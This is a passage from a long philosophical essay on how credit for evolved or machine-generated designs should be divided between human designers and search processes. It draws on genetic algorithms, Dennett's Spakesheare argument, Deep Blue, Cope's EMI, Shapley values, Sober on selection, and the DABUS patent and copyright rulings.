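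John Bracht, who heard Thomas present the program in 2001 and later worked with Dembski, concluded that it had created "no real novelty" beyond what the fitness function already contained. The desired network is the shortest one that connects all five points, and the program selected for short networks that connect all five points. Dembski likewise told Thomas that he had "front-loaded" the solution. Thomas answered that one might as well say that nails, lumber and a wish to save money contain the design of a house. He also asked what kind of explicit instruction would produce the desired result in only one run out of 200.

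He then deliberately added a solution to the starting population. Soap films stretched between pins form networks of this kind, and he chose a stable one that had never appeared in his runs, which he named "the Doggie". It did better than most of the random networks for several generations, but at 1,403 units it was at least 150 units longer than the networks that usually evolved, and it died out after about a dozen generations. In this case the designer's rule influenced the output more than a design he had supplied did.

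In August 2006 Thomas published the whole program and challenged his critics to work out the shortest network for six points in a rectangle. Ten years later, he recalled on The Panda's Thumb that an intelligent-design blogger had submitted a short network that was not the shortest. Several other entrants found the correct answer, some by hand and some with their own genetic algorithms. People could therefore find the solution, but not simply by looking at the fitness function.

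Thomas had also asked his critics to point to the code that contained the answer. Winston Ewert, Dembski and Marks replied in a 2012 paper, and *Memo to physicist David Thomas* (2012) reproduces the lines they chose, which gave every network in the starting population at least two extra junctions. Their paper also lists a restricted set of solutions, a rule that strengthened selection, and an encoding that happened to suit crossover. Evolution News and Views' *Applied Darwinism* (2012) concluded that a genetic algorithm helps only if someone who understands the problem builds a special version for it.

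Thomas had two main complaints about the paper. The first was that it judged the difficulty of his problem by an easier one, finding the shortest network without extra junctions. That network is 1,246 units long, and random sampling finds it quickly. His program had also found networks of 1,217 and 1,224 units, which the paper wrongly described as longer. The second complaint concerned code that placed the starting junctions near the centre. The critics had counted this code as active information, but Thomas had dropped it from a later, faster version because it was unnecessary.

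The 2012 paper did identify real contributions by Thomas. Starting with at least two junctions may well help a search whose best answer has three, but this is only a hint, because the search still has to find where the junctions go and what they connect. A reader who commented on the *Memo* defended the charge of front-loading by arguing that a programmer can supply a solution as a procedure, without storing its shape. Thomas did front-load the network in that sense, but anyone who states a problem precisely enough for a computer to work on it also front-loads a solution.

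Thomas's program also shows how much the number of bits depends on what counts as success. If only one of his 7 × 10^34 candidate strings counted, the difficulty would be about 116 bits. But the best network uses only three of the four available junctions, so the symbols for the fourth make no difference, and the other three can exchange labels. At least 1.5 billion strings therefore encode the same network, and the difficulty falls to roughly 85 bits. It would be lower still if success meant any of the dozen or so networks on which the runs settled. When an output surprises everyone, as the sacrifice did in Marks's swarm, people can choose it as the target for the probability calculation only after the run.

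### Why the average problem is not a real one

Another reply accepts the no-free-lunch theorems but denies that a search's average performance over all possible problems matters. On The Panda's Thumb, Thomas compares this to averaging over all habitats. Brown bears might evolve white fur after long enough in the Arctic, but nobody would expect it in the average of tundra, desert and rainforest. He had tried other rules in his own program, and it produced no compact networks when he rewarded length or ignored it. He wanted to know how the search performed with the rule he had chosen.

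Most of the fitness functions in the average can be specified only by listing a score for every candidate, which for the Weasel's phrases would take about 10^40 entries. Engineers instead write short rules about things like length or cost, and these usually give similar candidates similar scores. If a junction moves slightly, the length of Thomas's network changes slightly, so a fairly good network can often be improved by a small change.

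The theorems about searching for a search have a similar weakness. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, object that Dembski's average over all "searches" includes some that move towards lower fitness and others that ignore fitness. A designer who keeps the better candidates excludes both kinds. The figure of one strategy in 10^40 would describe the designer's task only if designers chose their methods at random from the whole collection.

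Dembski and Marks have an answer to both objections. They count a designer's knowledge that a problem belongs to a favourable class as information about the problem. They say that programmers with such knowledge usually supply the active information, and that their theorem is meant for cases where the knowledge is missing. This answer is consistent with their definitions, and the objections do not refute the mathematics.

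But the answer also reduces how much the designer must have contributed. Suppose an engineer picks one of eight standard search methods because she knows that similar candidates will have similar scores. Specifying her choice takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions would identify it. The search may still have 100 bits of active information, because a single general fact can make a method effective over an enormous number of candidates. Dembski and Marks could reply that earlier engineers had already narrowed the field to eight good methods. That may be true, but then part of the credit would go to those engineers instead of her.

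### Where the fit between search and problem comes from

The formula log2(q/p) contains only two probabilities, so it measures how well a search suits a problem but not how it came to suit it, or whether a person was responsible. If somebody tells the thief that the digits are even, he gains 5 bits. If he tries only even digits on a whim and the combination's digits happen to be even, he has the same chance of opening the lock and gains the same 5 bits, although nobody supplied any knowledge.

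Dembski and Marks mention that a safe can also be opened by listening to its tumblers. Listening works because of how the manufacturer made the tumblers move, but nobody would say the manufacturer opened the safe. Geometry helped Thomas's search in a similar way. He chose to score networks by their length, but he did not make short networks resemble one another. According to *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, the argument depicts natural selection in the same way, as only transferring into the genes information that already lies in how fitness changes from one genotype to the next.

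Dembski and Marks would agree that a search transfers information without creating it. They quote the physicist Leon Brillouin, who wrote that a computing machine creates no new information but performs "a very valuable transformation of known information". But if transferring information is not enough to deserve credit, many designers do not deserve it either. An engineer who chooses hill climbing for a smooth problem because of what she learned from a textbook is also passing on information she did not create. To credit her and not the search, Dembski and Marks would need to show that people can originate information in a way that machines cannot. Their 2012 paper describes the programmer as an intelligent agent who can put the necessary information into an algorithm. Active information is not evidence of this difference, however, because the formula is the same whoever or whatever chose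 the search.

The measure is more useful for ruling out explanations. When a search has 100 bits of active information, neither luck nor the number of attempts is a plausible explanation for its success, so something about the method must fit the problem, and an investigator can look for the source of that fit. In the Weasel program, the source is the phrase that Dawkins typed. In Thomas's program, it includes his rule about length, his decision to allow four junctions, and the geometry of the plane, which he did not choose. Even when the fit depends on the designer's choices, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much credit the designer deserves. If two engineers run the same program on the same problem, the active information is the same for both, even if one spent years working out the settings and the other downloaded them.

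## The case for crediting the search

Dembski and Marks's argument depends on people originating information in a way that machines cannot. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that people have any such power. He thought that human creativity is a kind of search, so a machine that does the design work has the same kind of claim to the result as a person who does it.

*In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001), a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, begins with a Victorian attack on Darwin. Dennett calls the attacker MacKenzie, but his full name was Robert Mackenzie Beverley. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* describes him as a poet and controversialist. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, published anonymously in 1867 (Dennett dates it to 1868), Beverley complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance"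 in the place of "Absolute Wisdom". He protested that, if Darwin was right, even a flawless machine could come about without anyone knowing how to build it.

Darwin's critic Robert Beverley thought it was absurd that a perfect machine could be made without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts this as a correct description of natural selection, and it also describes a genetic algorithm quite well. A random number generator and a scoring rule can produce a working circuit, although neither contains instructions for building one.

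### Design as costly work

Good designs are extremely rare among possible ones. To show how rare, Dennett borrows the Library of Babel from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Dennett's version holds every possible book of 500 pages, with 2,000 characters on each page and 100 characters to choose from. That makes 100^1,000,000 books, or a 1 followed by two million zeros. Almost all of them are gibberish, and a visitor starting at a random shelf would have practically no chance of finding a grammatical sentence.

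Dennett imagines a "Design Space" that contains every possible whale, car, poem, proof and symphony. Something has to search this space to find a good design, and the search takes time and energy. Dennett calls this work research and development. It is worthwhile only because good results can survive, spread and serve as starting points for further work, as in cumulative selection.

Some results also make later searches faster. Dennett calls these "cranes", and he thinks a mind is a crane built by earlier cranes. He contrasts them with "skyhooks", imaginary devices that would lift a design into place without the work of searching. Picasso supposedly boasted that he did not search but found. Dennett had seen an exhibition with dozens of Picasso's variations on a single theme, and he took these as evidence of a search. He thought Picasso had, at most, searched so efficiently that it didn't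 feel like searching.

Dennett acknowledges that he may seem to assume what he needs to prove. He replies that the work must get done somehow and that nobody has described another way of doing it. The lack of a rival theory is a reason to take his own seriously, but it doesn't establish that brains work as he says. His argument about credit needs only the weaker premise that nothing we know about human designers puts them in a different category from other searchers.

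### Spakesheare and Spamlet

Dennett imagines that Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*, and asks who wrote the play. He considers it irrelevant whether Frankenstein used flesh or silicon. To find the author, we have to look at what happens inside Spakesheare.

At one extreme, Frankenstein has stored the finished text in Spakesheare's memory, so he is the author and Spakesheare is an elaborate word processor. If Spakesheare also runs the text through a spell-checker, it makes a very small contribution. A book of a million characters has about a hundred million versions with a single wrong character, since each character could be any of 99 others, and correcting such an error covers almost none of the distance from gibberish to a play. If Spakesheare replaces badly chosen words with better ones, Dennett thinks it is beginning to do an author's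 work.

At the other extreme, Frankenstein gives Spakesheare a strong desire to write a play and a stock of false memories, including evenings at the theatre, unrequited loves and shameful betrayals. A news story prompts it to start. Spakesheare searches its memory for themes, combines them, criticises the results and dismantles most of them, evaluating its own standards as it goes. Frankenstein could not have foreseen the outcome in detail, so most of the search that led to *Spamlet*, and most of the authorship, took place inside Spakesheare.

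Dennett adds that Frankenstein would be the author after all if he had foreseen every step of this process and designed Spakesheare to produce exactly this play. Spakesheare would go through the same motions in both cases, so its internal activity cannot be enough to make it the author. Authorship depends on whether somebody had already found the play. Dennett says such foresight would be miraculous, and in practice Frankenstein could gain it only by working through the whole process himself, which would amount to writing the play first. Block gave the same reason for crediting the programmers of his lookup table, who had already thought of every sentence it printed.

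### Who beat Kasparov?

Dennett thought that real machines had already come close to the second extreme. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. Dennett credited the win to Deep Blue rather than to Murray Campbell or anyone else on the IBM team, because none of them could have devised a winning game against Kasparov.

The Deep Blue team would have agreed that the machine played better chess than they did. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* interviewed them in 1996, after Kasparov had won an earlier match. The programmer Joseph Hoane had seen Campbell, their best player, beat the machine's predecessor only once. Campbell said Deep Blue's moves were hard to explain because each came from a search of about 20 billion moves. Yet their manager, Chung-Jen Tan, described the match as "one person using a brain versus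 many people using a tool". By contrast, Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) quotes IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, as calling the machine "the world's best chess player".

The philosopher John Searle sided with Tan in The New York Review of Books. He explained that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, typically looking twelve moves ahead, scored each final position, and chose the move that led to the best score. Because people had designed the scoring function, he concluded that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers. He compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, which can beat any mathematician at arithmetic and is a credit to its makers. Searle also denied that Deep Blue understood chess, but that is a separate question from who found the moves.

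One episode from Deep Blue's development helps show how the work was divided. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), the machine's chief designer recalls that grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against it every day to expose its weaknesses. Chess books advise putting rooks on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns in the way. Benjamin pointed out that it can be better to gather pieces on a closed file and open it at the best moment. The team built a bonus for such positions into the hardware. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a closed file, and Kasparov lost after having to defend throughout.

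The strategic idea came from Benjamin, Hsu's team turned it into a rule, and Deep Blue found moves that applied it against Kasparov. Searle is right that people supplied much of what won the game, but nobody on the team had worked out those moves.

Dennett can grant the team's contribution and still reply that Kasparov also benefited from work he had not done, namely hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess exploration that reached him through players, coaches and books. Dennett repeated this in MIT Technology Review (2007) and discussed former champion Bobby Fischer's proposal to shuffle the back-row pieces before each game. This would make memorised openings almost useless to people and machines alike, and Dennett thought it unclear which side would suffer more.

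The comparison shows that a player can inherit knowledge and still deserve credit, but it doesn't make the two players equal. Kasparov could study past games and extract principles from them himself, whereas people gave Deep Blue most of its principles and, according to Hsu, it did little of its own tuning. Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, argued that Deep Blue really thought about its moves, but that its intelligence was largely human intelligence in another form. If credit depends on how much of the research and development each player did, Kasparov deserves more for his chess than Deep Blue does, even though he lost.

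### Cope and his shovel

Dennett's other example is EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program by the composer David Cope. Cope turned to computers when he could not write an opera he had agreed to deliver. According to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, he first programmed rules for writing hymns in the style of Bach, and the results were correct but lifeless. He then entered 300 of Bach's chorales note by note and wrote a program that cut them into fragments and recombined them as Bach tended to. In a later version he labelled passages by function, such as preparing for a phrase or completing one. One afternoon EMI produced 5,000 chorales while Cope was out buying a sandwich.

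Daniel Dennett concluded that David Cope had no more right to call himself the composer of the music written by his program EMI than Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, had to say he had beaten Kasparov. Most listeners could not tell EMI's Bach from the original, and its aria in the style of Puccini brought a lump to Dennett's throat. Given music by many composers along with its own earlier pieces, EMI developed what Dennett considered a style of its own.

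Cope disagreed. He called computers "wonderfully organized shovels" and said he would not credit a shovel with digging a hole. He also said he could have written the 5,000 chorales himself, given infinite time. But that doesn't mean he wrote them, and a monkey at a typewriter could produce *Hamlet* given infinite time. The shovel is also a poor comparison, because a digger decides where each shovelful comes from, whereas Cope did not choose the notes in any particular chorale.

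Cope was less strict about his next program, Emily Howell, which generated musical phrases for him to accept or reject. He said it had produced ideas he would never have thought of. According to The Atlas Society's *The Cyborg Variations*, Cope had listed himself "with EMI" as composer of the earlier music, but he named Emily Howell alone as the composer of her album and called himself a sidekick. This is surprising, because he shaped each of Emily Howell's pieces by accepting or rejecting phrases, but had not guided EMI's chorales this way while the program wrote them.

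EMI supports Dennett's argument less clearly than Deep Blue does. His test depends on how much of the search for a chorale had been done before EMI started. Bach had found the fragments and the habits for joining them, and Cope had found a way to describe those habits. EMI did the remaining work of combining the fragments into a new piece. That may be enough to deny Cope sole credit for a chorale, but a large share of the credit still belongs to Bach.

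### Credit for making a thing and credit for what it does

People, not an evolutionary search, designed Deep Blue and EMI, and each program then did work of its own. These examples support giving a machine credit for what it does, but whether a search process deserves credit for making the machine is a different question.

Dennett's account of design can support that claim too. He credits natural selection with the design of the skylark, and a genetic algorithm that evolves a circuit works on the same principle. If research and development deserves credit wherever it happens, the search deserves some for the circuit. Whether the circuit deserves credit for what it does afterwards is a separate question.

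Crediting a search for its product is different from crediting the product for what it does, and one can be justified without the other. In Mitchell's robot example, the search finds a path through the room and the robot follows the string that encodes it. The search may deserve credit for the path, but the string has no achievement of its own because it does no searching. Deep Blue is the reverse case, since people made the program and the program found the moves. If a genetic algorithm evolved a program that could play chess as well as Deep Blue, we could credit the algorithm with the program and the program with its games.

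Evidence that a search deserves credit for finding a product is poor evidence that the product deserves credit for what it does, and vice versa. For example, an evolved circuit might be a remarkable discovery even if it does nothing creative itself and only filters a radio signal.

### When doing the work is not enough

A calculator does all the work of multiplying 48,317 by 7,926, but nobody would call it the author of the answer. Dennett could reply that the calculator doesn't search. It follows a method that leads straight to the answer, and people finished the research and development behind that method long ago.

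But some machines search without becoming authors of what they find. A program could open the thief's lock by trying every combination in turn. We might credit the program with finding the combination, but the lock's owner chose it. A play is different because nobody has fixed its text in advance, and many texts would satisfy someone who wanted a play.

Leaving the result open is not enough to earn a process credit either. According to Pacific Standard, Haydn and others wrote music in the eighteenth century for a game in which players rolled dice to choose among 272 measures. The dice determined which piece the players heard, but few people would call them composers, because they did not test combinations or reject bad ones.

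Dennett's view is more convincing if it credits a process that tests possible results and selects one that nobody had decided on in advance. Many evolutionary searches do this. In Marks's swarm, for example, the code allowed a great many strategies, and the search kept the sacrifice because it scored better than the other strategies tried.

Credit cannot be simply proportional to effort. Blind typing would need far more attempts than Dawkins's Weasel program to reach the same target phrase, but that would be a strange reason to admire it more. Dennett is interested in how far a process moves through Design Space, regardless of how many steps it takes. He calls the spell-checker's contribution measurable but gives no unit for measuring it. Active information might provide one, but it doesn't show who supplied the advantage it measures.

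### The standard of success

Kazakçı's objection is also relevant here. Frankenstein gives Spakesheare the desire to write a play, but Spakesheare develops and revises its own standards for judging drafts. An ordinary genetic algorithm applies the fitness function its designer wrote and has no means of judging whether another goal would be better, so it resembles Spakesheare less than Dennett's general remarks about search might suggest.

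Work towards somebody else's goal can still deserve credit. The people who commissioned Cope's opera did not compose it, and Kasparov did not invent the rule that checkmate wins. But the standard used to judge success can contain part of the solution. The checkmate rule leaves open almost everything about how to win, whereas the bonus for gathering pieces behind a closed file contains a plan. Benjamin deserves the credit for thinking of that plan, though Deep Blue deserves some for carrying it out in the second game.

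The standard for Marks's swarm was survival time, which did not specify sacrifice or any other tactic. It was therefore closer to the rule about checkmate than to Benjamin's bonus, and the search has a stronger claim to credit for the idea of the sacrifice than Deep Blue has for its strategy in the second game. The search's claim is weaker when a designer rewards every intermediate stage, as Toffoli thought the evolution of a camera would require.

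### If authors have no essence

Dennett identifies no moment between the stored text and the full search at which Spakesheare becomes the author, and he thinks there is none to find. He does not consider authors a natural kind, meaning a category that, like gold, exists in nature whether or not anyone recognises it. In his view, anyone who insists that all authors share an essence is asking for another skyhook.

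He compares authors with biological species. One species splits into two by small steps, and the two look sharply separate only after the intermediate forms have disappeared. Culture may separate authors from their helpers in a similar way. A small child drawing a picture pushes away a parent's helping hand because she wants the picture to be hers, and doing so makes it more fully her own work. Art historians have conventions for less clear cases, such as paintings from Rubens's studio.

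Some claims of authorship are better than others, even though authorship has no essence. Without deciding what an author essentially is, investigators can use records and experiments to find out whether Frankenstein stored the text or Spakesheare searched for it, and who suggested the closed-file strategy. They may find that each party did part of the work.

The amount of search each party did cannot alone settle whom to honour or blame. Dennett accepts that people may want rules for assigning honour and blame, and says that such rules are possible, but he does not claim that we should have them. One reason to have them is that people respond to praise and blame. An engineer who expects blame for an unsafe bridge will check it more carefully, and one who expects praise for a good one may work harder. An ordinary genetic algorithm does not respond to praise or blame, so we can say that it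 found a design, and even that it did most of the design work, without having any reason to honour it.

Dennett's argument also limits the credit a human designer can claim. If nobody creates from nothing, every design owes something to earlier work, including the work of people who never intended to help. He ended his address by thanking 23 "co-authors", among them Cope, Searle, Shakespeare and Anonymous. He also thanked Beverley, who had written the sentence he contributed as ridicule.

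## Views that divide the credit, or deny that it can be divided

If the designer and the search both contribute to an output, the question of how much each contributed may have no answer. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But when one man prepares the mortar and his partner does the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick is no way to measure what each contributed. It makes no more sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. Lewontin argues that when causes interact to produce a single result, nobody can say how much of it each one contributed.

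The designer and the search usually depend on each other. A fitness function produces nothing until a computer applies it to candidates, and a genetic algorithm cannot choose parents without a fitness function.

### A worked example

Suppose a working circuit is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0. The designer produces 0 without a means of running a search, and the search produces 0 without a representation or fitness function, but together they produce 1.

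If we measure each contribution by what would be lost without it, the designer and the search each get credit for the whole circuit, since without either one there would be no circuit. Their contributions then add up to twice the circuit's value. If we instead measure what each could achieve alone, neither gets any credit.

Game theorists can divide the proceeds in such cases using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join. If the designer joins first, the designer adds 0 and the search then adds 1. If the search joins first, the search adds 0 and the designer then adds 1. Each therefore receives (0 + 1)/2, or one half.

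The split is equal because the rule requires the shares to add up to the total and parties with interchangeable contributions to receive the same share. These requirements are sensible for dividing money, but they are not evidence that the designer made half of the circuit and the search made the other half.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If one engineer writes the fitness function and another writes the representation, and the circuit needs both, the search's share falls from a half to a third, although the computer does the same work as before. If we also count the electricity company, each share falls to a quarter. Someone has to decide who is eligible for credit before applying the rule, and much of the disagreement is about that decision.

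Some questions about contributions can still be answered. If an engineer places three components by hand and a search independently places five others, we can measure their contributions by counting components. Lewontin also distinguishes analysing interacting causes from deciding which of two alternative causes was at work. Whether Dennett's Dr Frankenstein stored the text of *Spamlet* is a question about alternatives, so it can have an answer.

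### Comparing many runs

Scientists often respond to this difficulty by studying differences across a population. For example, they ask how much of the variation in people's heights is associated with variation in their genes, and how much with variation in their environments. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, even though it makes no sense to single out either factor for credit in an individual case.

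The equivalent for evolutionary search would be to compare the outputs of many designers and many searches. Suppose their outputs received these scores:

| | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Careless designer | 10 | 10 |
| Careful designer | 20 | 60 |

The same table applies to a company where every designer is careful and to one where every search is long, but all the variation comes from the length of the search in the first company and from the designers in the second. Lewontin calls this type of analysis "local" because its result depends on which combinations are common in the population.

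He also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If all four combinations in the table are equally common, the variance of the scores is 425. If the company makes every search long, half the designers score 10 and half score 60, and the variance rises to 625. So it would be a mistake to treat the total variance as the sum of two separate amounts, one due to the designers and one due to the searches.

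Lewontin preferred to study the full table, which biologists call a norm of reaction when it relates genes and environments to traits. For a search, ablation can fill in some of the entries. An engineer could learn from the table that a longer search does not help a careless designer, but not how many of the 60 points to credit to a careful one.

### Sober and Neander on what selection explains

Another approach divides the credit by the kind of fact each cause explains. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1984 that natural selection explains which traits are common in a population but not why any individual has its traits. For example, selection may explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes rather than short-necked ones, but not why a particular giraffe has a long neck.

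*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) sets out Sober's 1995 version of the argument. Two asexual organisms have different traits, G and B. Selection favours G, so the organism with G has two offspring, which inherit G, and the organism with B has none. If selection had favoured B, the organism with G might have had no offspring, or it might have had the same two, still with G. Either way, neither of those offspring would have had B. Sober concludes that selection explains why offspring with G exist, but not why either of them has G rather than B.

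He compares this to ordering dessert. His sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why he gets cake rather than ice cream.

Karen Neander, also a philosopher, replied that selection is cumulative, so it affects which variants can arise next. Suppose a population has 1,000 members, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of acquiring a second mutation that is useful only to members that already have a first. While only one member has the first mutation, the chance that the useful pair will appear in the next generation is 0.1 per cent. Once selection has spread the first mutation to everyone, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. Selection makes the combination far more likely without causing the second mutation.

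Sober's side can accept all of this. As Birch describes their position, selection can explain how a type of trait originates and how common it becomes. They deny only that it explains why a particular individual has the trait. Neander's argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks selection is merely a sieve, but it does not settle the dispute about individuals.

That dispute depends on what counts as the same individual, as Matthen (1999) pointed out in *Evolution, Wisconsin style*. If selection had gone differently a hundred generations ago, would this giraffe have had a shorter neck, or would a different giraffe have existed in its place? Sober's defenders usually say it would have been a different giraffe, because they hold a form of origin essentialism, on which an organism could not have had different parents.

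In *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, Helgeson (2015) argues that Sober's opponents need a theory of identity too. He imagines claiming that he arrived at work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he did not die in his sleep. Asked how he could have died and still arrived at 9:30, he points to security footage of his colleague Charlotte walking in. The explanation fails because Charlotte is a different person. We can usually avoid such mistakes by tracing a person back to the moment when the imagined story departs from the real one, but we cannot do this with a giraffe born long after that moment.

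Birch accepts Sober's claim about parents but disputes another premise, that selection is relevant only if changing selection would have given the same individual the other trait. He imagines a traveller stuck in London because of leaves on the line there and a drivers' strike in Paris. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got him to Paris, yet both help to explain why he is still in London. Birch prefers to start from the most plausible story in which the individual has the other trait and ask what would have had to be different. For a fish with gills instead of lungs, that would include the selection pressures on its ancestors. But Helgeson's objection still applies, because Birch has to say why the fish in this story is the same fish.

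### One evolved program

Suppose a genetic algorithm delivers a program that correctly sorts lists of numbers and contains a useful comparison instruction. Both sides agree that selection helps explain why the search delivered a program that sorts rather than one that doesn't. They disagree about why this particular program has the instruction.

For a program, the answer depends on how we identify it. If we identify a program by its text, a program without the instruction would be a different program. If we identify it by its parents, Sober's argument applies. If we identify it by its place in the computer's memory, a different selection rule could easily have put another instruction in that place, so selection does explain why the instruction is there. Programmers identify programs in all three ways, and it would be strange if the credit for a sorting program changed whenever they switched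 between them.

Sober's view suggests a limit on the credit that selection can earn. When a publisher picks the best of a thousand manuscripts, that choice explains why the shops are selling a good novel, but not why the novel has its plot, and nobody calls the publisher its author. A similar limit would apply to a search that drew a million random programs and kept the best. Cumulative selection is more like an editor who repeatedly sends the most promising drafts back for revision, since the editor's choices affect which sentences get written later. Neander's reply adds this influence on later drafts to the case for crediting the search.

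Selection is also only one part of a genetic algorithm. The search carries out the mutation, recombination and copying that put the comparison instruction into this program. Even if Sober is right that selection never explains an individual's traits, the search as a whole may explain them. His conclusion limits the credit due to the fitness function more than the credit due to the search, because the fitness function affects candidates only through selection.

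This makes the dispute a poor way to divide credit between the designer and the search. The designer wrote the rule the search uses to select, so if cumulative selection explains more than Sober allows, the designer's rule does too. Knowing why the program won would also not explain how it works. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about organisms, whose evolutionary history does not describe the mechanisms by which their traits develop.

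### The artist's signature

People often decide who made an artwork by recognising its style. In *Anonymity and Evolutionary Art*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2011) discusses whether an evolutionary search could produce art without a trace of the artist who set it up. She uses "personal signature" to mean the subtle features that let experts recognise an artist's work and that the artist may be unaware of.

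Her example is Paul Brown, who turned to computers as a young man because he hoped their impersonality would help him lose his signature. After some forty years, people who knew his work could still recognise it as his. Brown could not deliberately avoid the signature because he could not say what it was.

He then joined a team that was trying to evolve Drawbots, small wheeled robots that each had a retractable pen and the task of drawing lines. Random mutations would produce details that Brown had not specified, and unplanned events in the physical world might produce others. In the 1970s, for instance, the moving legs of a sculpture by Darrell Viner scratched the floor of the Royal Academy in London, and the pattern of scratches interested Viner so much that he later made art by simulating the process.

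Boden calls the fitness function the project's "Achilles' heel". It had to favour drawings that people would find acceptable without favouring drawings that looked like Brown's. She thought the team might manage this with simple features that appeal to people in general, such as shiny ink. The team was also considering holes, crossing lines and fractals (patterns that repeat at different scales). But if acceptable drawings required complex features that reflected Brown's own taste, his signature would probably survive.

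If the signature did survive, Boden thinks it would be bizarre to attribute the creativity to the robots, because the purpose of identifying a signature is to trace a work to one source. If the signature were lost, she still wouldn't give the robots all the credit, because people would have made the aesthetic decisions behind the fitness function. Brown's judgement would still be present, but as that of "a generic human being" and not of a particular artist. Even if a physical accident started a completely new style, the style would last only if Brown approved of it or it scored well on the fitness function developed under his direction. He could not take credit for starting such a style, though Boden suggests he might get some for causing it in this sense.

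Her argument shows that the absence of a signature is weak evidence that the artist contributed little. The presence of one is not conclusive either. The chorales produced by Cope's program EMI, for example, bore Bach's signature, but Bach did not write them. A signature is evidence of where a style came from, and a search can apply someone's style to a work they never imagined.

Boden also allows that the robots might develop their own signatures. A mutation might cause a sudden movement that left a distinctive mark, and later generations might inherit the movement if it did not reduce their fitness. An expert could then recognise one robot's drawings among those of its relatives. Just as Brown's style can be traced to Brown, this mark could be traced to the robot's own evolutionary history, although the robot would not have intended it.

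### Whom the law names

Courts and patent offices have to answer the question, because somebody has to own a patent or a copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler forced them to address it when he applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. DABUS uses neural networks rather than a genetic algorithm, but an evolved design raises the same legal question.

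The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected Thaler's patent applications in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that this means a human being. The judges said they did not need to consider the nature of invention, because the statute's wording decided the case. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023), although it assumed for the purposes of the case that DABUS had generated the designs on its own. It added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

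The US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance on inventorship in November 2025, replacing its guidance of February 2024. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same standard to every invention, whether or not the inventor used AI. A person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working solution rather than only a general goal or research plan.

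This standard can be hard for the designer of an evolutionary search to meet, because the fitness function usually states only a goal. An engineer who asks for a quieter fan and accepts whatever shape emerges may struggle to show that she conceived that shape. The 2024 guidance had been more favorable to designers, because it allowed that a person who designed or trained a system to obtain a particular solution to a specific problem could be an inventor. If no person conceived the shape, the law does not treat the search as the inventor, so the shape has no inventor and nobody can validly patent it.

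Copyright law in the United States has a similar rule. Thaler tried to register a picture, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that the author must be human. It noted that the Copyright Act measures the length of protection by the author's life and refers to the author's heirs and signature, none of which makes sense for a machine. The court did not decide whether building and using the system made Thaler himself the author, because he raised that argument too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

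These judges found only that a machine cannot legally be an inventor or an author, and the British judges did so while assuming that the machine had done all the work. These decisions are therefore no evidence against Dennett's view that a machine can deserve credit for what it finds.

A legislature can also make someone the legal author of a work they did not create. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 did this for works that a computer generates without a human author. The legal author was whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation. For the output of an evolutionary search, that would often be the designer of the search.

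Several people can also share legal credit for an invention without anyone measuring how much each contributed. Under the US Patent Act, people can be joint inventors even if they did different types or amounts of work. Unless they agree otherwise, each joint owner of the patent may use the whole invention without paying the others.

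## What experiments show about the contributions of designer and search

Researchers can find out what a part of a search contributes by changing it and running the search again. In an ablation, they remove the part and compare the results with those of the complete system. They have rarely used such tests to divide the credit for an output, but several experiments recorded what people supplied, what they changed along the way and what the search then produced.

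### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a genetic algorithm that designed a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip held an array of small logic cells, and software could change what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He allowed no parts outside the chip and no clock, although a clock would have made it easy to time the tones. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and many people thought it was impossible for a circuit of such cells to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer.

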